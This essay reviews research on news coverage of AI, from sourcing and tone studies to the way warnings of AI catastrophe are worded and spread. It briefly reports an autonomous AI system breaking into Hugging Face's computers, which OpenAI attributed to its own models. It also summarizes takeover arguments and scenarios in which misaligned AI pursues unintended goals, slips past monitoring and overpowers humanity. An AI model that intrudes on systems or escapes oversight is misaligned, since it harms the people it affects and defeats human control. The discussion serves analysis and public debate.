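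*Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) examined a sample of *New York Times* articles from January to March 2024. People in the commercial technology industry made up 67 percent of those the newspaper quoted and 61 percent of those it mentioned. Civil society organizations, such as charities and campaign groups, made up about 3.5 percent. Barakat does not give the number of articles, and three months dominated by corporate news could produce similar figures even if the reporting were excellent.

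The wording of the articles is better evidence of bias. The newspaper called people from companies "AI experts" but called a professor at Berkeley an "outside expert". One article quoted technology leaders by name, then summarized the worries of unnamed "civil society groups and academics" in a single sentence. Barakat also counted 180 uses of "chatbot" but fewer than 20 of "large language model" and "natural language processing", the terms for the underlying technology. The count is weaker evidence, because a general newspaper has good reason to prefer the word its readers know.

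Executives were still the main voices in 2026. CARMA, a firm that measures media coverage for companies, evaluated 6,006 articles published between January and June by 500 leading outlets in 45 countries and territories. In its report, *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026), chief executives made up 30 percent of commentators and other senior executives 25 percent, compared with 22 percent for regulators, 14 percent for academics and 1 percent for trade unions. Among the leaders of AI companies, Musk, Altman and Amodei received three quarters of the attention. The executives' share can't be read as a rise from the 33 percent of 2018, because the British study counted distinct sources in one country, while CARMA counted commentators around the world, including executives of companies that only use AI.

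Companies do not fully control how much attention they get. Anthropic had long presented itself as the careful AI company, and in 2025 it received 4 percent of the coverage of AI firms, against 22 percent for OpenAI, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*. Its share rose to 17 percent in the first half of 2026. Its message had hardly changed, but it had clashed publicly with the US government over export controls and military uses of AI, which gave journalists a conflict to report.

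### Tone before and after ChatGPT

Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz compiled the longest record of tone, analyzing 30 years of AI coverage in *The New York Times*. Anthis and colleagues note in their review that worry about losing control of AI grew over the period, but so did hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare. The articles remained more optimistic than pessimistic overall. Fear and hope can both increase because an article may contain either, both or neither, which regularly causes confusion in research on tone.

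Most studies of the years before ChatGPT found much the same thing. Nielsen cites a review of 30 publications, by Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues, which found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" in most of them. Coverage had also begun to grow well before the chatbots. In one study that Ryazanov and colleagues cite, about 40 percent of mentions of AI between 1991 and 2018 came from the final year.

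Ryazanov and colleagues studied how news about AI changed after ChatGPT launched on November 30, 2022. They collected 5,846 articles from the six months before the launch and the six months after it. The articles came from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, including the BBC, Fox News, the *Daily Mail* and *The Times of India*. Most earlier studies had relied on *The New York Times* and similar newspapers, which many people never read.

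According to the paper's results, media attention rose just over sixfold across the whole sample, from an average of 132 articles a month to 842. The abstract reports a tenfold rise, but coverage grew by about that much only on some sites, including the five based in India.

To measure how often the coverage linked AI to danger, the researchers ran software on the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. The software marks "semantic frames", which are standard situations with roles to fill, not the frames of political argument. For instance, a sentence about artists who warn against AI-generated images contains a Warning, with the artists as its speaker and the images as its topic. The researchers listed the frames related to danger, such as Warning and Risky situation, and compared how common they were before and after the launch.

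After the launch, the share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 percent. Part of this rise may be because the average article also mentioned AI a third more often, which gave it more chances to include a danger frame. Counting danger frames as a share of all frames in the sentences avoids this problem, and that share rose by about a quarter, from 1.76 to 2.19 percent. Warnings grew most, to as much as three times their earlier share.

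Two people then read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period, without relying on the software's labels. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Before the launch, many of these sentences described AI as protection against some other danger or contained no clear threat. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses, such as fraud and cheating in exams. References to "AI risks" with no indication of what might happen to whom also roughly doubled.

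This is good evidence that talk of danger increased, but it does not show that individual journalists became more worried, because the mix of outlets also changed. For example, only about 1 percent of the Fox News articles in the sample came from before the launch, so the comparison is partly between different newsrooms. The study also found that sentences describing AI as thinking, knowing or speaking fell from 3.22 to 2.33 percent of the total, even though the news now covered chatbots heavily.

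Tone changed differently in the specialist technology press. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Coverage in Technology-Focused News Media* (2025) used a language model to score the tone of 22,230 articles published up to July 2024 in ten outlets, including *Wired*, *The Verge* and TechCrunch. Coverage was positive overall, but after 2022 the positive and negative parts both grew while the neutral part shrank. The model was trained on tweets, which differ in style from news articles, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.

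Some newspapers were less enthusiastic than the early studies would suggest. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarizes an analysis of AI coverage in *The New York Times*, the Dutch *De Volkskrant* and the Brazilian *Folha de S.Paulo* between June 2020 and September 2023. It reports fascination with systems like ChatGPT, but also more criticism than the usual story about hype implies.

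### Which dangers, and where

Two newspapers can be equally negative about AI but report completely different dangers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, compared the dangers that reporters in six countries covered from January 2022 to October 2024. They used OpenAI's model GPT-4o to summarize every harm attributed to AI in 31,252 articles. It found harms in 12,385 articles and sorted them into seven categories from a catalog of AI risks compiled at MIT. On a sample of 300 harms, its choices closely matched the researchers' own.

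The table gives the three most common categories, as percentages of each country's articles that reported a harm. An article could count in more than one category.

| Country | Social, economic and environmental harm | Deliberate misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 44.6 | 32.5 | 24.2 |
| United States | 37.3 | 31.1 | 20.2 |
| United Kingdom | 36.8 | 38.0 | 21.2 |
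| Australia | 34.5 | 38.6 | 20.5 |
| India | 28.9 | 34.5 | 15.5 |
| Israel | 25.1 | 34.9 | 25.9 |

South African outlets gave the most attention to inequality, lost work and similar harms, while British and Australian ones wrote more about misuse, such as disinformation and cyberattacks. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the legacy of apartheid and the conflicts in the Middle East explain why South African and Israeli outlets wrote more about discrimination than those in other countries, which is plausible but untested. Failures of AI systems themselves, a category that includes dangerous capabilities and loss of control, appeared in about a fifth of the American articles. The least common category in every country was people's overreliance on AI and loss of independence to it.

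Political leaning made a larger difference than nationality in some categories. Among American outlets, discrimination appeared in 36.1 percent of articles from the right and 24.9 percent of those from the left, though the two sides raised opposite grievances under that category. Right-leaning outlets complained about chatbots biased against conservatives and about an image generator that showed the founding fathers as people of color. Left-leaning outlets wrote about mortgage software that turned down applicants of color and about a pregnant woman whom police arrested after a false facial recognition match.

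Left- and right-leaning American outlets also disagreed about what makes an AI system unsafe. Examples from the left were about weak safeguards that users could easily get around, while examples from the right were about systems that might wipe out humanity. Coverage in Britain was already split along political lines in 2018, before ChatGPT, with right-leaning outlets emphasizing economics and geopolitics and left-leaning ones emphasizing ethics and discrimination. The American finding rests on limited data, however, because only about 460 of the articles came from right-leaning outlets and the researchers could not collect most articles behind paywalls.

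### Why North American coverage looks more cautious

Muhammad Ittefaq and colleagues compared news about AI in 12 countries and found that North American coverage was more negative than coverage from other regions. This could mean that North American journalists are particularly worried about AI, or that they write negatively about most topics. Piper and Pearman (2026) set out to separate these explanations in *The Many Morals of AI*.

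Piper and Pearman chose 12 English-language news organizations, four in North America and the rest in China, India and the Middle East. A search for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" from January 2022 to September 9, 2024, produced 48,201 articles, many of which mentioned AI only in passing or were about Air India. They used GPT-4o to list each article's three main topics and kept the 8,924 articles that had AI among them. They also sampled 1,000 of the excluded articles per region to see how the same outlets wrote about other topics.

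GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash each wrote a one-sentence moral for every article, meaning the lesson a reader might take from it, and reduced that moral to at most three keywords. They also classified each article as positive, neutral or negative. Human raters found 96 percent of GPT-4o's keywords and 82 percent of Gemini's at least moderately relevant, though the two models often chose different words. Skepticism, risk, exploitation and greed appeared unusually often in the morals of North American stories, while development, prosperity and cooperation were more typical elsewhere.

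Piper and Pearman counted an article as cautionary if its keywords included any of 13 words, such as "risk", "ethics" and "privacy". The list is broad and includes "trust" and "security", which could easily come from a story that praises a product. By this measure, the share of cautionary articles was 15.1 percentage points higher in North America than in the other regions. When the researchers compared articles of the same tone, the gap fell to 5.0 points. It stayed between 3.9 and 6.3 points when they left out each newspaper in turn. North American outlets still differed from those in China and India, but no longer differed measurably from Middle Eastern ones.

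The paper's abstract attributes the extra caution largely to a general negativity in North American news, while its conclusion more cautiously calls the difference "substantially reduced". The conclusion's wording is better because the researchers adjusted for the tone of each AI article, not for how negative each region's news is in general. If North American journalists were negative only about AI, their AI articles would still be both more negative and more cautionary, and adjusting for tone would still shrink the gap. The fall from 15.1 to 5.0 points could therefore reflect either general negativity or negativity specific to AI.

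Comparing the AI articles with articles about other subjects provides a better test. In North America, an estimated 33.1 percent of the AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8 percent of the others. In the other regions, the estimates were 12.8 to 14.7 percent for AI articles and 14.9 to 24.5 percent for the others. North American outlets were thus more negative than outlets in other regions about both AI and other subjects, but they were less negative about AI than about other news. This supports the idea that their negativity is a general habit.

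Even this test is flawed. According to the paper's appendix, the language models were asked how each article portrayed AI, including the comparison articles, where AI was a side issue or absent. It is unclear what a model does when it has to judge how a story about an airline portrays AI. The comparison articles also all contained one of the search terms, so they are not a random sample of the news.

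Ownership is another possible explanation. *China Daily* is a state newspaper, and Alibaba, which develops AI models, owned the *South China Morning Post* during those years. Coverage in such outlets may be more positive because editors are limited in what they can safely print. If so, the difference in tone reflects the greater freedom of North American editors rather than unusual gloom in their coverage.

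Piper and Pearman included no European outlets, so North America may not be the most cautious region. Sanchis reports that in early 2026 European media portrayed AI's risks as more severe than media elsewhere did, while Chinese media gave the least emphasis to serious risks. Countries with a free press also differ from one another. Medianet (2025), an Australian media-monitoring company, reviewed more than 50,000 media and social media items from January to August 2025. It rated 71 percent of Australian coverage of AI as positive, but found that conversations on social media were mostly negative.

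### The turn in 2026

Piper and Pearman's articles end in September 2024, and the broadest figures for later coverage come from CARMA. The firm's report on the third quarter of 2026 covers 3,481 articles from 500 leading outlets in 44 countries and territories. *AI Reputation in Media* (Doglu, 2026), an article for the public relations trade, reports that fear overtook excitement for the first time. The table combines these results with the firm's earlier ones.

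| | 2025 | January–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 12,000 | 6,006 | 3,481 |
| Positive | 57% | 47% | 32% |
| Balanced | 26% | 12% | 32% |
| Negative | 13% | 28% | at most 36% |
| Risk rather than opportunity | 28% | 33% | 41% |
| Excitement | | 31% | 32% (September) |
| Fear and concern | | 25% | 38% (September) |

The well-known figures of 38 percent for fear and 32 percent for excitement describe September alone, not the whole quarter. They are shares of the "emotional signals" in the articles, which CARMA divides into excitement, trust, fear, anger and indifference. They do not measure the share of articles that were fearful or of readers who were afraid. Excitement was about as common in September as in the first half of the year, while fear became more common. The combined share of trust, anger and indifference fell from 44 percent to 30. Trust had been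 the largest of these three, at 26 percent, and probably lost some of its share.

Positive coverage fell by 15 points after June, but balanced coverage rose by 20, so negative and purely factual articles together became slightly less common. Many journalists seem to have put good and bad news into the same story. The clearest sign of a darker tone in the third quarter is that risk took up a larger share of coverage, although opportunity still accounted for 59 percent.

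An event explains part of the change. On July 16, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI system had broken into some of its computers. Five days later, OpenAI said that its own models were responsible. Doglu writes that reporters first treated this as a cybersecurity story and then as one about machines beyond human control. Because the tone of coverage followed events, it may well change back when events change.

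CARMA's report for the first half of the year does not explain whether people or software classified the articles, what counts as an emotional signal, or how often two coders would agree. The share of balanced articles went from 26 percent to 12 and then to 32 in less than two years. Journalism seldom changes that quickly, so the boundary between "balanced" and neighboring categories is probably unstable. CARMA sells this kind of analysis to companies, which is no reason to reject its figures, but without an explanation of the method, their general direction is more trustworthy than any single number.

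### How company news turns negative

Sourcing studies measure who supplies the news and tone studies measure how it sounds, so their findings can both be true. Executives are often the source of bad news. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reported that Amodei repeated his warning of a "serious employment crisis" in April 2026, right after Anthropic had unveiled a model so powerful that only a few partners could use it. Such a story covers a product launch and quotes a chief executive, but its tone is still alarming.

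Layoffs have the same effect. Sanchis found that 11 percent of the coverage of chief executives and AI was about job cuts. Of those articles, 52 percent were negative and 18 percent were positive. Many of the executives talked about retraining and higher productivity, but the headlines were about the job cuts.

Journalists also include other people's views when they cover a company's announcement. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied three leading American dailies and found that coverage was cautious overall and focused more on present uses than on speculation. It was more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. A company can therefore choose the subject of a story but lose control of its tone when the reporter interviews someone else. In CARMA's figures, likewise, articles that featured chief executives were the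 most positive and those that featured other journalists were the most negative.

Another reason is that other sections of the newspaper now cover AI. Piper and Pearman found that North American articles were most negative about AI in politics, and also negative about media and law, but fairly positive about healthcare, finance and computer chips. By CARMA's count, stories about companies adopting AI became less common in 2026, and stories about regulation became more common. If a newspaper runs fewer articles about hospitals and more about lawsuits, its coverage of AI will become more negative even if its reporters' opinions don't change.

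Studies disagree about the tone of AI news partly because they measure it differently. Ryazanov and colleagues found a danger frame in 44.8 percent of articles after ChatGPT's launch, and Allaham and colleagues found a harm in about 40 percent of theirs. Both figures are compatible with CARMA's finding that 57 percent of coverage in 2025 was positive, because a positive article can also mention a risk. Studies that look for any sign of danger make the news seem darker than studies that give each article a single rating. The results also depend on which outlets are studied, since technology sites and Australian newspapers are more positive than the leading American dailies.

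Researchers still disagree about whether journalists are critical enough. Nielsen concludes that they often take companies' claims at face value, while Vicsek and colleagues credit them with putting biased claims into context. The two views rest partly on evidence from different years, since most of the research Nielsen reviews predates the chatbot boom. An article can also be negative without being critical, as when a reporter passes on an executive's prediction that AI will abolish half of all office jobs without asking how the executive knows. Some critics of the press say that reporters also repeat warnings of extinction uncritically.

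Tone scores would count the unexamined prediction as evidence of growing scrutiny, even though the reporter did not scrutinize it. To settle the matter, researchers would have to record whether the reporter checked each claim, for example by asking for the data behind it or returning a year later to see what had happened. None of the large counts of AI news does this, and such checks would appear in the follow-up stories that Porto misses.

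## How warnings of catastrophe are worded and spread

The warnings of extinction that reporters pass on grew out of older concerns among writers and scientists. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day rule the world and its inhabitants. The mathematician Alan Turing, who referred to Butler in a 1951 lecture, expected that thinking machines, if they were possible, would eventually take control, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that the purpose people give a machine may differ from the one they had in mind, and that the machine may act too fast for them to step in. In 1965 I. J. Good, who had broken codes with Turing during the war, described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would design better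 machines, which could design better ones still. Good called such a machine the last invention humanity need ever make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to control it.

Turing, Wiener and Good had already made most of today's case for existential risk, but none of them called for a halt to AI development. Good remarked that hardly anyone made his point outside science fiction.

The press took up the subject in 2014, when the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, a book-length version of the argument. Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and said AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In October he told an audience at MIT that AI developers were "summoning the demon". In December the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Musk and Hawking were already famous, and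 their warnings fit in a sentence, while Bostrom's argument ran to several hundred pages. Critch and Krueger (2020) note in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* that media reports leaned heavily on sensational fiction, which put some academics off the subject.

### The open letter

An open letter gives reporters a date, a demand and a list of signatories to check for famous names. In its first open letter on AI, in 2015, the Future of Life Institute praised the technology's potential and encouraged research on making it reliable. In March 2023, the institute called for a pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4.

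The Future of Life Institute's letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asks four questions: whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda, automate away all the jobs, develop nonhuman minds that might replace us, and risk losing control of our civilization. The first two could appeal to people who had never thought about extinction. The letter's first footnote begins with a citation of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, whose authors publicly rejected the letter within days.

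The signatories wanted a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, and a government moratorium if the labs refused. During the pause, labs and outside experts were to write safety rules to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing facilities, watermarks on synthetic content, liability for harm and public money for safety research.

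Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories when the letter launched. The Future of Life Institute had 27,565 by May 5, and its *FLI Open Letters* page later showed 31,810. The signatories included Bengio, Musk, the AI critic Gary Marcus and Emad Mostaque, who ran an AI company. A long letter that raises several worries can attract such a mixed group, but it also gives every reader something to reject.

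An open letter is easy to misreport. Two days after launching its letter, the Future of Life Institute had to explain in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it was not asking for a halt to all AI research, although the letter had already said so. Nobody can speak for thousands of signatories about what a text means, and the institute noted that its answers did not necessarily reflect their views.

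The letter's precedents were also weak. To show that society can stop a dangerous technology, it listed human cloning, heritable changes to human genes, eugenics and gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous. Few companies stood to earn billions from any of these. No leading AI lab had paused by the end of the six months, but this had no bearing on whether the worry was justified.

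### The one-sentence statement

David Krueger, who co-wrote the 2020 report, proposed a single sentence that more people could agree on. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it on May 30, 2023. It stated that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other society-wide dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the preamble explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the sentence was meant to open up discussion.

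The signatories listed in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) include Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Yudkowsky also signed, as the blog post *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) points out, although he had refused to sign an open letter two months earlier. Meta's leaders did not sign. The organizers confirmed each signature by email or personal contact.

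The range of people who signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk made it hard to describe the worry as a fringe belief. But the statement could attract so many signatories only because it left out how likely extinction was, when and how it would happen, and what policy should follow. Sam Altman and Eliezer Yudkowsky could both sign it, though Altman went on building larger models and Yudkowsky wanted them shut down. The statement is good evidence that many leading researchers took the risk seriously in 2023, but it gives little indication of how large they thought the risk was.

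The organizers' own headline, "Risk of Extinction from AI on Scale with Nuclear War", went further than the statement. The signatories had agreed only that the two risks deserve similar priority, but someone who read just the headline could think they had called the risks equally large.

### Pandemics, bombs and other analogies

Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, used the comparison with pandemics to argue for preparing early, since few people had thought about pandemics before COVID-19. He used the comparison with nuclear war to argue for cooperation between governments, which have so far managed to limit that risk. Both comparisons are fair as reasons to think that a neglected danger can be real and that rivals can cooperate.

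Comparisons with pandemics and nuclear weapons are much less useful for estimating the danger of AI. Pandemics have happened many times, so researchers can study how often they occur and how many people they kill. Atomic bombs had destroyed two cities before anyone negotiated a treaty about them, so physicists knew what they would do. There is no such record for superhuman AI. Nuclear inspectors can also look for uranium and plutonium, whereas anyone who steals an AI model can copy the file. Advanced chips are easier to count, which is why so many proposals for controlling AI focus on them. AI companies also expect to sell their models to nearly everybody, while a bomb has no commercial use.

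Critch and Krueger also point out that society usually learns from its mistakes with a new technology, but nobody could learn from a mistake that killed everyone. The survivors of a pandemic, by contrast, can build better hospitals.

People who dislike an analogy can usually find another that supports the opposite conclusion. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence is a harder problem than nuclear weapons, which cannot copy themselves, improve themselves or outthink their owners. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that nuclear weapons developed from lethal explosives, while the precursors of superintelligence have mostly been fairly harmless chat assistants. Neither comparison settles how hard it would be to control superintelligence, which does not yet exist.

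### The case for bluntness

On March 29, 2023, the day most newspapers reported the pause letter, *Time* published *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, in which Yudkowsky (2023) explained why he had not signed it. He respected those who had but thought the letter understated the problem and asked for too little. He wanted an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. In his view, governments should shut down the big computer clusters, track every advanced chip sold and be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent large training runs.

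A reporter raised *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* at a White House press briefing. On the Effective Altruism Forum, much of the argument over the article was about the airstrike. Some readers saw it as ordinary treaty enforcement, stated more frankly than usual. Others pointed out that Yudkowsky's target was a country outside the agreement, which would never have consented to enforcement. One reader noted that Israel's strikes on reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 had not led to war, and another replied that neither country had nuclear weapons.

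Several readers feared that the article would make the whole field lose credibility. One of them showed it to four friends who did not work on AI. One friend thought a drastic slowdown was sensible, given how worried the experts were. Another favored safeguards but found the article overwrought and saw gaps in its argument. These reactions are anecdotal, and learning how readers in general respond requires experiments that vary the wording.

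Yudkowsky made the same case at length with Soares, who is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organization Yudkowsky co-founded. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reached the *New York Times* bestseller list. Their argument has four main steps:

1. Engineers grow an AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its output improves, so they do not know what those numbers will make it do.
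2. Training a system to succeed also trains it to behave as if it wanted things, much as a chess program defends its queen.
3. What it wants will probably differ from what its trainers intended. Evolution favored people who had children, and people ended up with a taste for ice cream and a use for contraception.
4. A superintelligence with such goals would have little reason to keep humans around, and it would win any fight.

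Kraus thinks that steps three and four are unproven. AI companies can stop partway to check the results and change the test, which no engineer could do with evolution. Intelligence alone would also not give an AI power, since it would still need laboratories, time for experiments and a way past other AI systems monitoring it. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nobody knows how to keep the monitoring systems loyal either. Their thesis applies to AI built with "anything remotely like current techniques", a condition their book's title omits.

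In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the blogger Scott Alexander recalls asking MIRI why he should recommend it for a grant over better-connected groups, and MIRI answered "moral clarity". Alexander, a moderate, puts the chance of disaster below 25 percent and favors gradual measures, which MIRI compares to wearing a hard hat against an asteroid. He observes that both camps say what they sincerely believe, and that each also thinks its own message is better publicity.

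Vivid warnings can also draw people into building AI, as Altman's remark about the founding of OpenAI suggests. Transformer's *Book Review* describes Yudkowsky's early warnings as "not just alarming, but intoxicating".

### The dated scenario

Most warnings leave out when and how the catastrophe would happen. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, includes both (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025). Daniel Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI, Eli Lifland is a successful forecaster, and Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it readable. In the scenario, an invented company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own research until, in 2027, its systems surpass humans at every task. In one ending, a race with China continues and the AI destroys humanity. The other ending, in which the company slows down, is more hopeful.

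The team wrote the scenario one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 role-playing exercises and comments from more than 100 people. They defended the dates and numbers by arguing that anyone can later check a concrete forecast, unlike a vague one, which can never turn out wrong. Almost a million people visited the website within weeks. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

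Detail makes a story easier to believe but less likely to come true. If a scenario has ten independent details, each with an 80 percent chance of coming true, all ten will come true only about 11 percent of the time. Lifland acknowledges this in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview. For instance, the AI 2027 team had to choose particular goals for its fictional AI, and recalled giving that choice perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of being right. Whether a single detail turns out right or wrong is therefore weak evidence about the general picture.

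The title of *AI 2027* caused more trouble than the details because many readers mistook the authors' mode, the single most likely year, for their median, the date by which they thought the event as likely as not. Someone might give 2027 a 20 percent chance, more than any other year, and still see only a 50 percent chance that the AI in the scenario arrives by the end of 2029. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 before publication, and other team members had later medians. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" version of events. The authors added a note about this to the website in November 2025, seven months after the launch.

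The note came too late to prevent the confusion. In January 2026 newspapers ran a story, published in the Irish Examiner as *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, that Kokotajlo had "rolled back" his date for doom. His group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that several newspapers had exaggerated the change by comparing its old mode with a new median. It conceded that it had not displayed the old medians prominently. By the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasts had become slightly shorter again. In July 2026 the group published *AI 2040*, a plan for delaying superintelligence until that year. The date is a goal, but readers of the earlier scenario could easily mistake it for a forecast.

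### The demand for prohibition

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a new statement of about 30 words. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could do so safely and "strong public buy-in". AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) counted more than 700 signatories at the launch, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* reported over 50,000 soon afterward. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. Prince Harry and a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff also signed.

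The statement improved on the 2023 letter by being shorter and by having conditions instead of a six-month deadline that could pass with nothing done. It was also more specific than the one-sentence statement because it included a policy. But it left unclear who would decide that scientists agreed, how much public support would be enough, and how anyone would recognize a forbidden project before it succeeded.

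Even signatories of the call for a prohibition read it differently. The institute's press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed, as saying that it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal global ban. Both readings fit the text, but a company that thinks it can prove its system safe would find Russell's much easier to accept.

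In a poll of Americans that the institute published at the same time, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported the existing, unregulated course. Tegmark summarized the result as "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure counts everyone outside the 5 percent as an opponent, including any who were undecided. The 64 percent figure is the better measure of opposition, and it is already a clear majority.

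### What a P(doom) figure measures

Many warnings now include a number, but each speaker privately decides which outcomes count toward P(doom) and by what date. Suppose an imaginary researcher, Ana, thinks there is a 40 percent chance that someone will build superhuman AI by 2035 and a 90 percent chance by 2100. If someone does, she sees a 5 percent chance of extinction, another 15 percent chance that people survive but permanently lose control of their affairs, and another 10 percent chance of a disaster that kills at least a billion people but from which humanity recovers. For simplicity, assume that any catastrophe follows soon after the AI and that the risk is the same whenever the AI is built. Ana's P(doom) is then the chance that someone builds the AI by the chosen date multiplied by the chance of the chosen outcomes if they do.

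| What counts as doom | By 2035 | By 2100 | Assuming someone builds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 2% | 4.5% | 5% |
| Extinction or permanent loss of control | 8% | 18% | 20% |
| Either of these, or a billion deaths | 12% | 27% | 30% |

Ana can honestly give any answer from 2 to 30 percent without changing her mind. If she told a reporter 2 percent and a colleague with identical opinions said 30 percent, the two would seem to disagree deeply.

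A person's overall estimate can also differ from their estimate for a world where policies stay the same. Ana's 20 percent might be an average of 30 percent under present policies and 10 percent under a strict treaty, if she thinks the two are equally likely. If asked about the risk under present policies, she would say 30 percent.

People who estimate the risk from AI vary in how much they specify. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic specified both an event and a period when he put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10 percent. Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI. That estimate, which Kraus considers overconfident, was for one person's death and had no time limit.

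Surveys have the same problem. Critch and Krueger cite one from 2016 that went to 1,634 researchers who had published at a leading AI conference. Asked about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median respondent gave a 5 percent chance to an "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)" outcome and 20 percent to an extremely good one. The 5 percent figure is therefore conditional on such machines existing, has no deadline and covers more than extinction. It does not mean that 5 percent of researchers expected doom. After ten years of rapid progress, it also doesn't show what researchers think now.

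Some sceptics reach a low probability of doom by multiplying the chances of the steps it requires. Superhuman AI must be built, spread through the economy and then defeat humans, and if each step has a 50 percent chance, the chance of all three is 12.5 percent. Alexander calls this a reasonable answer but doubts that anyone can honestly put the chance of disaster in the next decade below 5 or 10 percent. He gives little support for that minimum. But multiplication can mislead in either direction. Dividing the story into more steps can shrink the estimate, and the result is too low if success at one step makes the next more likely. A single overall guess avoids that error but doesn't show the reasoning behind it.

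No one can check a P(doom) like a weather forecast, by seeing whether it rains on 10 percent of the days given a 10 percent chance. Yet its size matters a great deal for policy. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum thought that Yudkowsky's proposals made sense for someone who put the risk above 99 percent under business as usual, but were "absolutely insane" for someone who put it below 20 percent. Far less drastic measures, such as outside testing of new models, could be worthwhile at either level of risk.

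### Crying wolf

In their 2020 report, Critch and Krueger treated bad public discussion as a danger in itself, because a society that cannot discuss a risk sensibly cannot manage it. One cause they described was alarmism, in which people raise so many unreasonable concerns about human survival that the public stops listening, as in the fable of the boy who cried wolf. They also worried that the subject could become partisan, as climate change has in the United States, that researchers might keep dangerous details secret from each other, and that real risks would seem silly because they resemble Hollywood films.

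A danger with a 10 percent chance of happening usually won't happen, but warning about it may still have been reasonable. The boy in the fable lied about seeing a wolf. A shepherd who honestly mistook a dog for a wolf in the dark would deserve more patience, but the villagers, who see only an empty field, can't easily tell the two apart. People who warn about AI can help by stating how likely they think the danger is and when they expect it. If they say only "Everyone will die", they can't later claim that the warning was reasonable and the outcome was lucky.

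Fear of looking alarmist can also cause harm. Critch and Krueger cite research suggesting that climate scientists may understate their estimates for this reason. Alexander gives examples of harm from both false alarms and dismissed warnings. Governments forcibly sterilized millions of people in response to predictions of overpopulation that did not come true. In early 2020, much of the media dismissed worries about the new coronavirus as speculative, and the United States was unprepared when it arrived. People who ignore every alarm will be right most of the time, but the harm will be terrible when they are wrong.

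### What survival so far can prove

The absence of such a catastrophe so far is weak evidence against a warning about systems stronger than the ones in use, though people often cite it in reply to all these warnings. Critch and Krueger wrote in 2020 that the AI of the day posed no existential risk, and Yudkowsky and Soares say the same of present systems. Believers and sceptics therefore both expected to be alive in 2026. If someone thinks a warning has a 20 percent chance of being correct, and that humanity's chance of surviving until now was 99 percent if it is correct and 100 percent if it is not, then by Bayes' rule survival should lower the 20 percent only to 19.8 percent.

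A dated prediction can be checked once the date passes. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe by the end of 2030 at 70 percent and another puts it at 5 percent. If no catastrophe has happened by then, the first had given that outcome a 30 percent chance and the second 95 percent, so someone who trusted them equally should now find the second about three times as credible. Despite its title, the *AI 2027* team always gave a good deal of probability to later years, so an uneventful 2027 would count only mildly against its forecast. Each uneventful year after that would count for more. Readers can judge the scenario sooner by its smaller predictions about sales, chips and coding.

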